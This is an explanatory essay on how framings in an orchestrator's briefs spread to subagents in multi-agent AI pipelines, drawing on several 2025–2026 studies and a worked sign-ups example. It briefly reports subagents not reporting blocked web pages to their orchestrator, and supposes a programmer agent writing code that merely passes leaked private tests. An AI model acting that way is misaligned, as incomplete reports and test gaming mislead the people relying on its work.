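# How framings spread across subagents in multi-agent orchestration pipelines

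## How an orchestrator passes work to subagents, and what a framing is

In a multi-agent orchestration pipeline, one AI agent, the orchestrator, divides a user's request into parts, assigns them to several other agents, called subagents, and combines their results. Each agent is a language model, a program that reads and writes text, running in a loop with tools such as web search until it finishes its task.

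The orchestrator and its subagents communicate mostly through text. The orchestrator writes each subagent a brief, which sets out what to do, and the subagent sends back a report. A model's context is all the text it can see when it writes its next output, and a subagent usually starts with a fresh one. It doesn't see the user's own words, the orchestrator's reasoning or the other briefs unless the orchestrator copies them in. The subagent therefore has little information to check an assumption in its brief against, and five subagents with similar briefs can agree because they all started from the same assumption. The handoffs, where one agent's text becomes another agent's starting material, are the places to watch.

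### A working pipeline: Claude's Research feature

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, uses a pipeline of this kind for Claude's Research feature. Its engineers described the design in *How we built our multi-agent research system* (June 2025).

When a user submits a question, the orchestrator plans an approach and saves the plan to external memory so that it isn't lost if the context grows past 200,000 tokens (the word fragments that models read and write), the point at which the system cuts it off. The orchestrator then creates subagents, typically three to five at a time, each with its own research task. Each subagent searches, evaluates the results, adjusts its next query and eventually returns its findings. The orchestrator reads the findings together and decides whether it needs more. If it does, it revises its strategy or creates more subagents. Once it has enough, a separate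 agent matches the claims in the draft to their source documents and adds citations, and the answer goes to the user.

Anthropic gives compression as one reason to use subagents instead of having one agent do everything in one long context. A subagent can read a great deal and return only the important part, which keeps the orchestrator's context short. Anthropic's later guide, *Building multi-agent systems*, gives the example of a customer-support agent that needs to look up an order while diagnosing a technical fault. The order history runs to more than 2,000 tokens, nearly all of them irrelevant to the diagnosis, and a model's answers can get worse as its context fills with irrelevant material. So a subagent reads the history and passes on the 50 to 100 tokens that the main agent needs.

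The June 2025 post also argues that separate contexts make the investigations more independent. Each subagent has its own instructions, tools and line of search, which reduces path dependency, the tendency of an investigation to keep following its first finds. Separate contexts do keep one subagent's early finds from steering another's search, but the same orchestrator still writes all the briefs. Compression also requires choosing which 50 to 100 tokens matter, usually before anyone knows the answer.

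Anthropic reported that, on its internal research test, a pipeline with Claude Opus 4 as orchestrator and Claude Sonnet 4 subagents outperformed a single Opus 4 agent by 90.2%. It did not publish the two scores, so the gain could be a rise from 10% to 19% or from 50% to 95%. One test question asked for every board member of the information-technology companies in the S&P 500. The pipeline found the answers by splitting the list among subagents, while the single agent searched slowly, one step at a time, and failed.

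In Anthropic's data, agents used about four times as many tokens as an ordinary chat and multi-agent systems about fifteen times as many, so a pipeline used nearly four times as many as a single agent. In the later guide, the multiple is three to ten for equivalent tasks. Much of the performance gain from multi-agent systems may come simply from using more tokens. Token use alone explained 80% of the variance in performance on BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure information on the web, and Anthropic attributes the success of multi-agent systems mainly to the number of tokens they can devote to a question.

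In early versions, the orchestrator's briefs were too vague. A brief could be as short as "research the semiconductor shortage", and the subagents had to guess the rest. In one run, one subagent looked into the car industry's 2021 chip crisis while two others duplicated each other's work on 2025 supply chains. To fix this, Anthropic had the orchestrator give each subagent an objective, an output format, guidance on tools and sources, and clear boundaries for its task. The added detail makes the task clearer, but a longer brief also gives the orchestrator more room to presume an answer.

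A mistaken brief was hard to correct once the subagents had started. The orchestrator in the 2025 system waited for each batch of subagents to finish before doing anything else. It could not redirect them midway, and they could not consult one another, so a subagent that doubted its brief could say so only in its report.

By late 2026, delegation has become an ordinary product feature. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, hands a task to a subagent when the task matches that subagent's description, according to Anthropic's documentation. On 16 October, OpenAI began to let some ChatGPT subscribers send one request to several agents at once, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Begins Rolling Out Parallel Agents to Eligible ChatGPT Pro Users* (2026). The orchestrator design also suits what current models do well, because the brief gives each subagent a defined input and the report is a defined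 output. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) reported in August that agents cooperate efficiently when they can treat each other as tool calls, with defined inputs and outputs, but struggle when they have to deal with each other as long-lived peers.

Advice on when to delegate has meanwhile shifted towards delegating less. On 22 October, Anthropic's *Building agents* (2026) recommended that customers consider folding subagents back into one main agent, which loads instructions and tools only as it needs them. Cornelißen (2026), in *Anthropic rät von Subagenten-Wildwuchs ab*, reports that one customer measured about twice the speed of its earlier multi-agent set-up. Cornelißen also lists handoffs among the faults of large multi-agent set-ups, because each handoff is a summary and summaries lose details. Zhang (2026), in *When Are Parallel Subagents Effective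 for Coding?*, measured accuracy gains of only 1 to 5 percentage points on randomly drawn programming tasks, at up to 3.8 times the cost.

### What a framing is

In an invented example, a company changes its prices at the start of March. A website update also breaks the counter that records sign-ups, so the March count falls. In April a user asks an orchestrator why sign-ups fell in March. The orchestrator asks five subagents to find which part of the new pricing drove customers away. All five study pricing, and none checks the counter. Each reports a plausible explanation, and the orchestrator tells the user that the new prices caused the drop.

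The orchestrator chose a question that left out the real cause, though it didn't invent any evidence. Psychologists and communication scholars have studied choices like this in people for decades. *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice* (Tversky and Kahneman, 1981) uses "decision frame" for a person's view of the available acts, their possible outcomes and the probabilities that link acts to outcomes. It shows that rewording the same problem could reverse people's preferences, in choices about both money and human lives. *Framing* (Entman, 1993) defines framing as selecting some aspects of a perceived reality and making them "more salient" in a text, so as to promote a particular definition of the problem, explanation of its cause, moral judgement or remedy.

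Entman's version fits a pipeline more closely because it locates the frame in a text, and a subagent receives text. It needs adjusting, though, because "promote" suggests a purpose, and an orchestrator can slant a brief without one. In a pipeline, then, a framing is a choice of question, category, presumed cause or emphasis that makes some answers easier to reach than others, even if every stated fact is true.

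Papers on multi-agent systems often mix framings with false facts and biases. A false fact is a statement that somebody can look up and find wrong, such as a brief giving the price rise as 20% when the price list shows 12%. "Bias" in these papers can mean prejudice about groups of people, as when a subagent assumes without evidence that older customers left because they could not work the new payment page. It can also mean a group's influence on its members. For example, a subagent may suspect the counter but drop its suspicion after reading four reports that give pricing as the cause.

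A framing could cause each of the five subagents to miss the counter even if they all worked alone, without prejudice and with accurate figures.

The line between a framing and a false fact is blurred. The question "Which part of the new pricing drove customers away" assumes that pricing drove customers away, which turns out to be false, but a fact-checker could easily miss this because it is a premise of the question. If the orchestrator instead wrote "examine how customers responded to the new pricing", the brief would contain no false statement, and all five subagents would still study pricing.

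False facts, group influence and framings each need a different test. A tester can find a false fact by checking the text against a record, and can measure group influence by comparing an agent's answer when it works alone with its answer after it has read the others. Detecting a framing requires running the same job again with the question asked differently and checking whether the conclusion changes.

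Most experiments on how errors spread between agents measure false facts or group bias. Applying their results to framing therefore requires a separate argument for each experiment, and some of these arguments are much stronger than others. Two experiments from Anthropic's August 2026 article show this range.

In the first, a listener agent made ten to fifteen decisions, such as which of several routes to take, in a world it could not observe. It relied on partly overlapping reports from four scripted scouts. One scout lied at a fixed rate, and the listener had no warning that any of them might lie. At higher rates of lying, Anthropic's Mythos 5 model kept its accuracy near 0.85, while the company's Sonnet models fell to 0.62. The listener could catch the liar because a false report eventually contradicts an honest one. Five truthful reports about pricing may never contradict each other,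 so a model could do very well on this test and still miss the broken counter.

The other experiment comes closer. Groups of four agents chose between two options, for instance in hiring or investment. The facts that all four held favoured the wrong option, but individual agents also held facts the others lacked, and these should have settled the choice in favour of the right one. The agents discussed the choice and then voted. Groups of Mythos 5 agents picked the right option about 85% of the time and groups of other models only 17% to 36%, although a single agent with all the facts was right nearly every time. Here, as in a framing, true facts led to a wrong answer because of which ones were prominent. But the subagents in Anthropic's research system don't talk to each other or vote. An orchestrator that reads all their reports is in some ways more like the single agent with all the facts,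 but only if the decisive fact gets into a report.

### Where a framing can enter

The four such places in the sign-ups case are the division of the work, the brief, the report and the synthesis. A framing at any one of them can be enough to lose the counter.

The orchestrator might split the question into the headline price, the end of the free plan, the switch to annual billing, the layout of the pricing page and competitors' offers. Each is sensible to study, but none includes the counter, and no subagent can detect the gap because each receives only its own part. If the orchestrator had divided the work by where evidence might lie (web traffic, payment records, support messages, recent changes to the site's code), at least one subagent would have been working near the fault.

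An orchestrator can divide a task well and still give a subagent slanted instructions. Suppose it gives one subagent the payment records and tells it to find which part of the new pricing drove customers away. The subagent will look for cancellations and sort them by plan, and it will find some, since every month has some. The orchestrator added the assumption that pricing was to blame, as orchestrators sometimes do. The user had already introduced another by asking "Why did sign-ups fall", which assumes that they fell, when all anyone knew was that the recorded number fell. An orchestrator that passed the user's exact words to every subagent would have passed on that assumption too.

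Now suppose the brief is neutral, and the subagent with the payment records finds the clue. The counter recorded 3,000 sign-ups in February and 2,000 in March, but 600 new customers made a first payment in each month. Recorded sign-ups fell by a third while the number of new payers stayed the same, which is odd enough that somebody should check the counter. But the subagent has to summarize its work in a few lines. If it has settled on pricing as the theme, it may write that the share of recorded sign-ups who went on to pay rose from 20% to 30%, so the new prices did not deter serious buyers. The arithmetic is correct, but the orchestrator sees only the percentages and not the counts that suggested a problem with the counter.

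Even if the raw counts reach the orchestrator, they are one awkward line in five reports, four of them about pricing. When it writes the final synthesis, the orchestrator decides what to put first, what to mention only in passing and what to leave out. It may also cite the agreement among the reports as evidence, but the strength of that evidence depends on how the subagents came to agree.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a subagent with an open question names pricing as the cause 80% of the time when pricing is the true cause, and 20% of the time when the counter is broken. One report that names pricing then multiplies the odds in favour of pricing by 0.8/0.2, or 4. If the subagents' errors are independent, five such reports multiply the odds by 4^5, or 1,024. If all five subagents instead get the slanted brief, which asks them to name the part of the pricing at fault, each will name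 one whether or not pricing was the cause. Both probabilities are then close to 100%, so the five reports together multiply the odds by about 1. In both cases, the final answer can include the same statement that five analyses agree on pricing.

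## Deciding whether to split the work

The surest way to keep an orchestrator from slanting a brief is to have it do the work itself. A single agent that handles the whole sign-ups question in one context has both the user's own words and the raw counts, uncondensed. It loses whatever the subagents would have added. Researchers have mostly measured that loss by success on test tasks, where a wrong answer caused by a framing counts the same as one caused by an arithmetic error. Their results therefore show how often splitting the work helps, but not how much of the harm from splitting comes from framings.

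### Single agents against teams

Anthropic's pipeline beat its single agent, but pipelines of that kind also use several times as many tokens. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, set out to compare designs at the same budget. They gave the same prompts and tools to five designs:

- a single agent
- three "independent" agents, whose outputs the system joins end to end without comparing them
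- a "centralized" system, in which an orchestrator directs three subagents for up to five rounds
- a "decentralized" system, in which three agents debate for three rounds
- a "hybrid" system, which has an orchestrator and also lets subagents message each other

The centralized design is the closest to Claude's Research feature. Kim and colleagues ran each design with eight or nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on six benchmarks, for a total of 260 configurations. The changes in the table are relative to the single agent's score, so +80.8% on Finance Agent is a rise from 34.9% to 63.1%.

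| Benchmark | Task | Single agent's success | Change with independent agents | Change with an orchestrator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finance Agent | Answering financial analysts' questions | 34.9% | +57% | +80.8% |
| BrowseComp-Plus | Finding information across web pages | 31.8% | −35% | +0.2% |
| Terminal-Bench | Command-line jobs | 34.4% | +1.7% | −19.2% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Fixing reported software faults | 52.2% | −14.9% | −3.1% |
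| PlanCraft | Crafting items in Minecraft | 56.8% | −70.0% | −50.3% |
| Workbench | Office tasks such as email and calendars | 62.9% | −11% | −1.2% |

From the execution logs, it seems that Finance Agent and PlanCraft had such different results because a finance question splits into parts that hardly depend on each other and a crafting task doesn't. For a question about a merger, one subagent can follow the news and the regulators, another can read the company's filings, and a third can assess the effect on operations. A single agent asked to craft a diorite wall looks up the recipe, moves the stone into the grid and crafts it, in three turns. When the orchestrator split the same task, it gave one subagent the recipe, another the inventory (which every agent could see anyway) and a third the crafting, and it used up budget on messages between them.

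Across all six benchmarks, the orchestrated system succeeded 46.3% of the time and the single agent 46.6%, but the orchestrated system took an average of 27.7 turns and the single agent 7.2. The independent agents succeeded only 37.0% of the time, which is weak evidence against keeping subagents apart because nothing in that design compared their answers.

The budgets may also have been less equal than Kim and colleagues intended. They report a mean of 4,800 reasoning tokens per trial for every design. But they also report that the centralized system had nearly the same success rate as the single agent and less than a third as many successes per thousand tokens, which implies that the centralized system used about three times as many tokens. If so, the tie understates how well the single agent did.

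Agents that work in pairs seem to do worse still. In Stanford HAI's *AI Coding Agents Fail at Teamwork*, the computer scientist Diyi Yang says the best coding agents lose nearly half their capability this way. But those agents had to coordinate with each other, which an orchestrator's subagents mostly don't.

### The 45% threshold

Kim and colleagues also fitted a formula that predicts a configuration's success from the model's ability, the number of tools, the number of agents and several measures of coordination. They used it to derive a threshold of about 45%. Once a single agent succeeds on that share of tasks, extra agents tend to stop helping or start to do harm. This makes sense, since a better single agent leaves fewer failures for a team to fix, while the team still has to spend effort on coordination.

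The evidence for the exact threshold is mixed. The threshold depends on an interaction between the single agent's score and the number of agents. That interaction was statistically significant (p = 0.004), but not after Kim and colleagues accounted for the similarity of results from the same benchmark (p = 0.105). The single agent's score on its own remained significant, which they cite as confirmation. But its coefficient is positive, so by itself it mostly shows that tasks that are easy for one agent are also easy for a team. On SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench, the threshold gave the right prediction in 15 of 16 cases, though each score there comes from only 20 tasks and is uncertain by about 20 percentage points either way.

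The threshold is more useful for ruling out delegation than for justifying it. Single agents averaged below 45% on three of the six benchmarks. Adding an orchestrator raised the score by four-fifths on Finance Agent, made no difference on BrowseComp-Plus and cut the score by a fifth on Terminal-Bench. In the journal version, *Capable language models can outgrow the benefits of collaboration* (2026), Kim and colleagues call the threshold a practical selection rule rather than a universal principle.

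They also tried the formula on three newer models on BrowseComp-Plus. GPT-5.2 scored 45% as a single agent and 48% with its best team, Gemini 3 Pro went from 36% to 50%, and Gemini 3 Flash from 34% to 48%. GPT-5.2, which was right at the threshold, gained the least, as the rule would predict. But the formula also predicted that the hybrid design would be best for all three models, which was wrong each time.

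### What the 17.2 and 4.4 figures measure

This study's most quoted figures are its "error amplification" values of 17.2 for independent agents and 4.4 for centralized ones. The 17.2 cannot mean that a group of independent agents is 17 times as likely to be wrong as one agent, because the single agent failed 53.4% of the time on average, and 17.2 times that is more than 900%.

The current version of the paper separates two measures. The first is the team's failure rate divided by the single agent's. Calculated from the average success rates, this ratio is 1.18 (63.0/53.4) for independent agents and 1.01 (53.7/53.4) for centralized ones. The 17.2 and 4.4 are values of the second measure, which Kim and colleagues call trace-level. It is meant to capture the extra computation from coordination failures between agents. They estimated it from the tokens in the execution logs but give no formula.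 Independent agents have the highest value, which is odd because Kim and colleagues elsewhere report a coordination failure rate of 0% for them, on the grounds that they never coordinate.

Even as a measure of extra work, the amplification factor doesn't significantly predict success once the formula includes the other measures (p = 0.658). Its interaction with the single agent's score does (p = 0.022, or 0.030 after allowing for similar results within a benchmark), and the journal version keeps this as a second finding. I wouldn't rely on it, because it isn't among the three results that survived a correction for testing 19 coefficients.

 

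Kim and colleagues also used a single amplification value for each design across all six benchmarks. With only five values, the formula can't easily separate the effect of amplification from the effects of other differences between the designs.

Banu (2026), in *Biological Motifs for Agentic Control*, presents the two figures alongside a bound on failure probability. Suppose *n* agents each do a separate part of a job, each independently gets its part wrong with probability *p*, and one wrong part spoils the result. The job then fails with probability 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*, which is at most *np*, so the team is at most *n* times as likely to fail as one agent. If an orchestrator catches a fraction *d* of the errors, this limit falls from *n* to *n*(1 − *d*). With three agents and *p* = 0.1, the job fails with probability 0.271, or 2.71 times as often as with a single agent. Catching half the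 errors lowers this to 0.143, or 1.43 times.

If 17.2 and 4.4 are read as ratios of error rates, both exceed the bound, which allows a ratio of at most 3 for the three agents Kim and colleagues used. Banu reads them this way and finds them qualitatively consistent with the bound, while warning readers not to plug them in directly. The actual ratios of error rates, 1.18 and 1.01, are within the bound and in the order Banu predicts. But this is a weak test, because the single agent failed 53.4% of the time, so even a system that always failed would have a ratio of only 1.87.

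Banu's *d* is still useful for thinking about framings. An orchestrator catches errors by comparing the reports with each other and with the task. This works for some errors. Kim and colleagues found logical contradictions at a rate of 9.1% with an orchestrator, compared with 12.3% to 18.7% at baseline. But if the orchestrator mistakenly told all five subagents to study pricing, their reports will agree with each other and with the task as the orchestrator wrote it, so *d* is close to zero for that mistake.

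### What a handoff costs

Tran and Kiela (2026) also make a theoretical argument for the single agent, which Anchan and Sen summarize in *Attention Tax, Handoff Tax* (2026). It starts from the data processing inequality, a theorem that processing a message can't add information about what the message describes. A subagent's report is a processed version of what the subagent read, so an agent that reads the originals with the same number of reasoning tokens should do at least as well. Tran and Kiela confirmed this for three model families on multi-hop questions, which require combining several facts.

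The argument assumes that an agent uses a long context as effectively as a short one. When Tran and Kiela masked and replaced parts of the context, heavy damage reversed the result, and the multi-agent systems performed better.

Anchan and Sen built a simplified model of this trade-off, in which a job is a chain of steps. A single agent's context grows with every step and its accuracy falls. They call this loss of accuracy the attention tax. A fresh agent avoids most of it but has to start from a summary, and they call the harm from relying on that summary the handoff tax.

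To measure the handoff tax, they run the same stretch of work twice, once from the full history and once from the summary. The loss for each run is the negative logarithm of its probability of success, which lets losses add up over steps. The run from the summary has an advantage that has nothing to do with the summary's quality, namely a shorter context, so they add that advantage back:

*handoff tax = loss from summary − loss from full history + loss due to the full history's extra length*

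The worked example is an agent that reconciles a ledger, one transaction per step. The task statement takes 1,000 tokens, each transaction adds 400, and a summary takes 300. The loss per step is 0.002 plus 0.000005 for every token in the context. Each handoff adds 0.02 to the loss, roughly a 2% chance of failure.

A chain of agents that hands off after every transaction is more accurate than a single agent only on ledgers of 22 transactions or more. Each new agent in the chain works with 1,700 tokens, while the single agent has 5,800 by step 12. The extra 4,100 tokens lower its accuracy by 0.0205, slightly more than a handoff would. From that step on, each handoff prevents more loss of accuracy than it causes, but the chain still has to make up for the earlier handoffs, which caused more than they prevented. If a handoff lowers accuracy by 0.05, the threshold rises to 52 transactions. If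 accuracy doesn't fall with context length at all, the single agent is never worse.

Anchan and Sen then ran a ledger task on gpt-oss-20b, a small open model, with a handoff after every five transactions. On ledgers of 20 transactions, the chain got the final balance right 64% of the time and the single agent 49%. At 100 transactions, the rates were 10% for the chain and 0% for the single agent. Their measurements put the crossover at 10 transactions, but they tested no ledger that short, so the experiment doesn't show that a single agent does better on small jobs. The measured handoff tax was 0.036, with an interval from −0.10 to 0.18, so it could be zero. The model also performed much worse as its context grew, failing 2.7% of steps with under 2,000 tokens in context and 71% with more than 36,000. With a model that handles long contexts better, the crossover would come later.

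The ledger task is also unusually easy to hand off. The instructions list what each note should pass on (the balance, the open holds and the last twelve transactions), and no later step requires looking further back than that. In the sign-ups case, nobody knows beforehand that the raw February and March counts will matter, so a summary is much more likely to omit them.

Who designs the split also matters. Anchan and Sen cite an audit by Jwalapuram and colleagues that used a task with investors' transactions buried in long price tables. An expert's split raised GPT-5's score from 57.0 to 96.5, while automated multi-agent frameworks gained at most 6.6 points. An orchestrator that devises its own split for each request is more like the automated frameworks than the expert.

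### When a single context is the problem

An agent working in a single context can still adopt a framing, even though there are no handoffs. Suppose the lone agent in the sign-ups case reads the pricing announcement first and decides prices are to blame. That idea stays in its context while it reads the payment records and support messages. Anthropic hoped to reduce this path dependency by using separate contexts.

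The evidence here is about errors rather than framings. Anchan and Sen cite Sinha and colleagues, who found that accuracy falls over a long task partly because errors already in the context make further errors more likely. They also cite work since Huang and colleagues in which models that reviewed their own answers without new information tended to repeat their mistakes. Anchan and Sen suspect that a checker with a fresh context would share fewer of the first agent's errors, but describe this as plausible rather than established.

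Separate contexts help only if the agents don't all fail together. Suppose each agent has a 5.5% chance of a wrong answer and, 12% of the time, a shared cause such as a slanted brief makes all of them right or all of them wrong. In Anchan and Sen's model, the error rate of a majority vote then approaches 12% of 5.5%, or about 0.7%, as more agents are added. If a shared cause decides every time, the error rate stays at 5.5% however many agents vote.

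The same budget could instead let one agent think for longer. With enough agents, voting is more accurate if the errors they share are rarer than the errors a single agent would still make no matter how long it thought.

### When to delegate

The question about board members of S&P 500 technology companies is a good one to delegate. Subagents can look up each company separately, there is a lot to read, and the orchestrator can specify what they should report (a list of names) before it knows any of the answers.

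The sign-ups question is a poor candidate for splitting. The cause is unknown, any record might hold the clue, and it only shows up when somebody compares the sign-up counts with the payment counts. If the records fit comfortably in one context, one agent should read them all. If they don't, the orchestrator can divide them by source and ask for the raw figures as well as the conclusions. If a lone agent seems to have settled on pricing as the cause too early, giving one fresh agent the records but not the theory is a better use of tokens than giving five subagents the theory.

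For a pipeline that will handle many similar requests, it is worth running a single agent on a sample of them first. If the agent does well, a team can add little. If it does badly, the decision to split the work depends on why it failed. Subagents can help if the agent ran out of context, but they tend to make things worse if it failed because the steps depend on each other.

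## Writing the brief

To write a brief, the orchestrator has to reword the user's request, even if only to split it into parts. The reworded task may differ from what the user asked for, and it is usually the only version the subagent gets.

Some products encourage heavy rewording. Kolev (2026) complained about this in *Orchestrator agent pollutes and overrides prompt context passed to sub-agents*, a post on the forum of the programming tool Cursor. Kolev had typed a one-line request to open pull requests (proposals to merge code changes), and the orchestrator turned it into a long brief with its own account of the project, numbered steps and some out-of-date task lists. Cursor replied that the model was following instructions to write "a highly detailed task description with all necessary context" because the subagent can't see the user's message.

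That instruction works well when the orchestrator has the details. When it doesn't, it may fill the gap with guesses.

### Delegating simple questions

Stojanovska, Kirsten and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Delegation*, tested delegation on lists of simple factual questions. Each list had up to five items that didn't depend on each other, so the tasks should have suited delegation well. They compared four set-ups:

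- no tools, where one model answers from memory
- a single agent that searches the web itself
- forced delegation, where an orchestrator with no web access has to give each item to a subagent that can search
- optional delegation, where the orchestrator may answer an item from memory or delegate it

In both kinds of delegation, the orchestrator and its subagents ran on the same model. Each subagent started with a fresh context and returned only its final report to the orchestrator. The four models, Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5, gpt-oss-120b and Qwen3-30B, all date from 2025, so newer models may write better briefs.

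The questions came from four datasets: books' publication years, Nobel laureates' ages when they received their prizes, countries' economic growth rates, and the launch years of products that had won a design award. Stojanovska and colleagues split each dataset at the models' knowledge cutoff, the date their training data ends. The older half covered 2014 to 2019, or 2021 for products, and the newer half covered 2025 and 2026. A model may recognise a 2016 novel from its title but can't recognise a 2026 one.

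The table gives the share of items each set-up got right, averaged over the models and datasets.

| Set-up | Before the cutoff | After the cutoff |
|---|---|---|
| No tools | 0.53 | 0.01 |
| Single agent | 0.77 | 0.75 |
| Optional delegation | 0.74 | 0.64 |
| Forced delegation | 0.77 | 0.66 |

Forced delegation did as well as the single agent on older facts but 9 points worse on newer ones. Optional delegation did slightly worse still, partly because the orchestrators answered 21% of items from memory and got some of them wrong.

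Results varied a lot around the averages. Across the 32 combinations of model, dataset and period, forced delegation scored lower than the single agent in 21 and higher in 10. Delegation raised Qwen's score in six of its eight combinations, by as much as 25 points on new products. GPT-5, which scored highest as a single agent, lost the most from delegation.

A shortage of searches is an unlikely explanation. The orchestrator could call two subagents per item, and each could search twice, so delegation allowed up to four searches per item, compared with the single agent's two. However, the single agent had more freedom to use its searches on the hard items.

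### Guesses that become instructions

The requests about books listed five titles and asked when each came out, without saying the titles were books. The orchestrators had instructions to make each part "self-contained", and they often did so by adding a detail. GPT-5 named a medium, such as "novel", in up to 98% of its first briefs on older books.

Stojanovska and colleagues used another model to pick out details that the request didn't contain, and measured how many were correct. The table shows the percentage of added media that were correct. It covers the single agent's first search for each title and, under forced delegation, the first brief.

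| Model | Single agent, older books | Single agent, 2026 books | Forced delegation, older books | Forced delegation, 2026 books |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 91 | 63 | 93 | 6 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 58 | 28 | 58 | 21 |
| Qwen3-30B | 82 | no figure | 69 | 22 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 99 | 0 | 64 | 0 |

With optional delegation, GPT-5 was right about the medium of a 2026 book only 4% of the time. Every author that an orchestrator added for a 2026 book was wrong. GPT-5 named authors much less often for the new books, so it seems to have had some ability to detect unfamiliar titles, but it still added other details.

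One of GPT-5's briefs shows how an orchestrator's framing can make an answer wrong. *The Night We Met* is both a 2026 novel by Abby Jimenez and a song by the band Lord Huron. The orchestrator asked its subagent for the song's release year, naming the band, and the subagent correctly answered 2015. Neither the brief nor the report contained a false statement, but the final answer was wrong because the orchestrator had treated the title as a song.

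In the other case, the title was *The Calamity Club*, a 2026 novel by Kathryn Stockett. The orchestrator asked for "the most notable film or short film" with exactly that title. The novel appeared three times in the subagent's search results, but the subagent accepted the premise that the title belonged to a film and guessed the year 1913. The orchestrator then gave the user that year. The subagent could have reported that it had found a new book but no such film.

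Single agents guess too, but their guesses seem to do less damage. When Claude worked alone, every medium it added for 2026 books was wrong, but it still got 90% of those books right. A wrong guess in a search query may waste only that search, because the agent still has the user's request and can see that "film" was its own addition. A subagent that reads "film" in its brief can't tell whether the word came from the user.

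Splitting the list also removes a clue. A single agent that finds the first title is a novel has some reason to expect the second to be one too, but a subagent given only one title can't make that inference. This could be part of why GPT-5 was right about the medium 63% of the time as a single agent and 6% as an orchestrator, though the study doesn't test it.

The results don't support blaming the whole loss of accuracy on guesses like these. GPT-5's accuracy fell most on economic growth in 2025, from 0.89 as a single agent to 0.35 with forced delegation, and a growth rate has no medium or author to get wrong. The books are better evidence that such guesses reduce accuracy. GPT-5 fell from 0.91 to 0.60 on the 2026 titles, and wrong categories are a likely cause, but the 0.60 comes from only 20 prompts and has a 95% confidence interval of 0.46 to 0.72.

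### Blocked pages and rejected answers

Part of the loss on growth rates probably came from web pages that the subagents couldn't open. In one case, the orchestrator told its subagent to take the figure from the World Bank's website, but the page blocked automated visitors. The subagent didn't report this, and the orchestrator sent out further requests that were blocked too. Naming a source in a brief therefore assumes that the subagent can open it.

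A single agent sees the error message and can try another site. When access to a page was blocked, single agents got about 73% of the items right, compared with 54% under forced delegation and 52% under optional delegation.

Orchestrators also rejected some correct answers. A gpt-oss subagent correctly reported that the novel *A Gathering of Shadows* came out in 2016, but the orchestrator had the year as 2022 and wrote, "Subagent is wrong." Orchestrators challenged only 0.2% to 0.3% of correct reports, but they sent the same question out again after 6.4% of correct reports on older facts and 8.8% on newer ones. Repeating the question mostly wastes tokens, and it is a poor check on a framing if the second brief repeats the first one's assumption.

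Stojanovska and colleagues tried two fixes, both extra instructions. Telling agents not to repeat a search had little effect. The share of repeated searches fell from 19.4% to 17.7% for Qwen and rose from 4.4% to 6.6% for GPT-5.

The other instruction told subagents to report any page they couldn't open. On the 2025 growth rates, GPT-5 gained 8 points under optional delegation, reaching 0.51, and 9 points under forced delegation, reaching 0.44. gpt-oss lost as much as GPT-5 gained, falling to 0.62 and 0.64. Each score comes from 30 prompts, and three of the four new scores lie inside the 95% interval around the old one, so much of the change could be chance. Even with the instruction, GPT-5 got only about half the questions right when it delegated, against 89% when it did its own searching.

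### Why banning assumptions can also hurt

An orchestrator can add useful details that the user didn't give. One of the titles in the study by Stojanovska and colleagues was *Sebring*, a 2016 novel by Kristen Ashley. Sebring is also a town in Florida with a famous motor race, so the title alone is a poor search term. The orchestrator added the author's name, which helped the subagent find the right book. This is a reason to doubt that orchestrators should be forbidden to add anything the user didn't say, though the study didn't test such a ban.

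When GPT-5 added an author to a brief on an older book under forced delegation, it was right 95% of the time. A ban on added details would remove these useful ones along with the harmful ones. Ideally, an orchestrator would add a detail only when it recognises the title, but GPT-5's briefs on the 2026 books suggest that it can't reliably tell when it does.

### Leaving out what the subagent needs

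A brief can also mislead by omission. In *AppSci-Bench*, Srivastava, Kaur and colleagues (2026) had models build AI agents for business customers. An orchestrator interviewed a simulated customer, then wrote instructions for a coding subagent.

In one task, the finished product had to review contracts, which arrived in a field called "file_data". The orchestrator had that name in its own instructions, but in one run with Claude Opus 4.8 it left the name out of the brief and wrote "The document text is whatever is in the input". The subagent had to guess the name and wrote code that looked for "content", "data" or "b64", so the product never read any of the contracts.

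Searching the brief for the exact name gives an unusually clean measure of what paraphrase loses. In 29 of 292 builds, the orchestrator had the name but never passed it on. All 29 were in the three tasks that used attachments, where the rate was 23%. Of these, 24 came from the contract-review task, whose specification had no separate section on the data format, so the name was probably easier to overlook.

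On that task, the builds that lost the name scored 0.18 on average and the others 0.44. Some of this gap must come from differences between the models, since the weaker ones lost the name more often and also tend to build worse products. Claude Opus 5 and Kimi K3 never lost it in 18 builds each, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 lost it in 4 each, and gpt-oss-120b lost it in 8.

The orchestrators were told to provide "relevant context" but not told to copy the data format exactly. Srivastava and colleagues also ran three of the models in their makers' own coding tools, where the agent that writes the code can read the specification file itself. None of those builds failed to read an attachment. The tools differ in other ways, so this isn't a controlled test of copying, but the result fits the explanation.

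Another 25 builds failed because they returned results in the wrong format. In 19 of those, the orchestrator had never asked the customer what the format was, so it couldn't pass that on.

*PerspectiveGap* (Sun, Ren and colleagues, 2026) tests how well models decide which subagent needs which information. Each of its 110 scenarios describes two to six roles and supplies 7 to 13 pieces of information. The model has to give every role exactly the pieces it needs, by sorting them in one test and by writing the briefs in another. One piece is always a decoy, such as advice on formatting prompts, which helps the orchestrator but none of the subagents.

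The 33 models passed 17.2% of the time on average. GPT-5.5 did best at 62.0%, while the later GPT-5.6 Sol passed only 35.7% of the time, so newer models don't necessarily write better briefs. The pass rates understate the quality of the briefs, because one misplaced piece fails the whole scenario. In the sorting test, GPT-5.5 gave the roles 96% of what they needed but passed only 55.5% of the time.

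The most worrying result for framing is how often models left out the shared background, the description of the overall problem that several roles need. In Sun and colleagues' breakdown for 27 of the models, the models omitted it for 12% to 39% of the roles that do the work and 17% to 45% of the roles that review it, depending on the scenario's structure. A reviewer without the background can check the work against the brief but can hardly judge whether the brief fits the problem.

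Giving every subagent all the information isn't safe. If a reviewer holds private tests for a program and the orchestrator also sends them to the programmer, the programmer can write code that passes those tests without solving the problem. In the sorting test, the models sent about two pieces of information per scenario to roles that shouldn't have had them.

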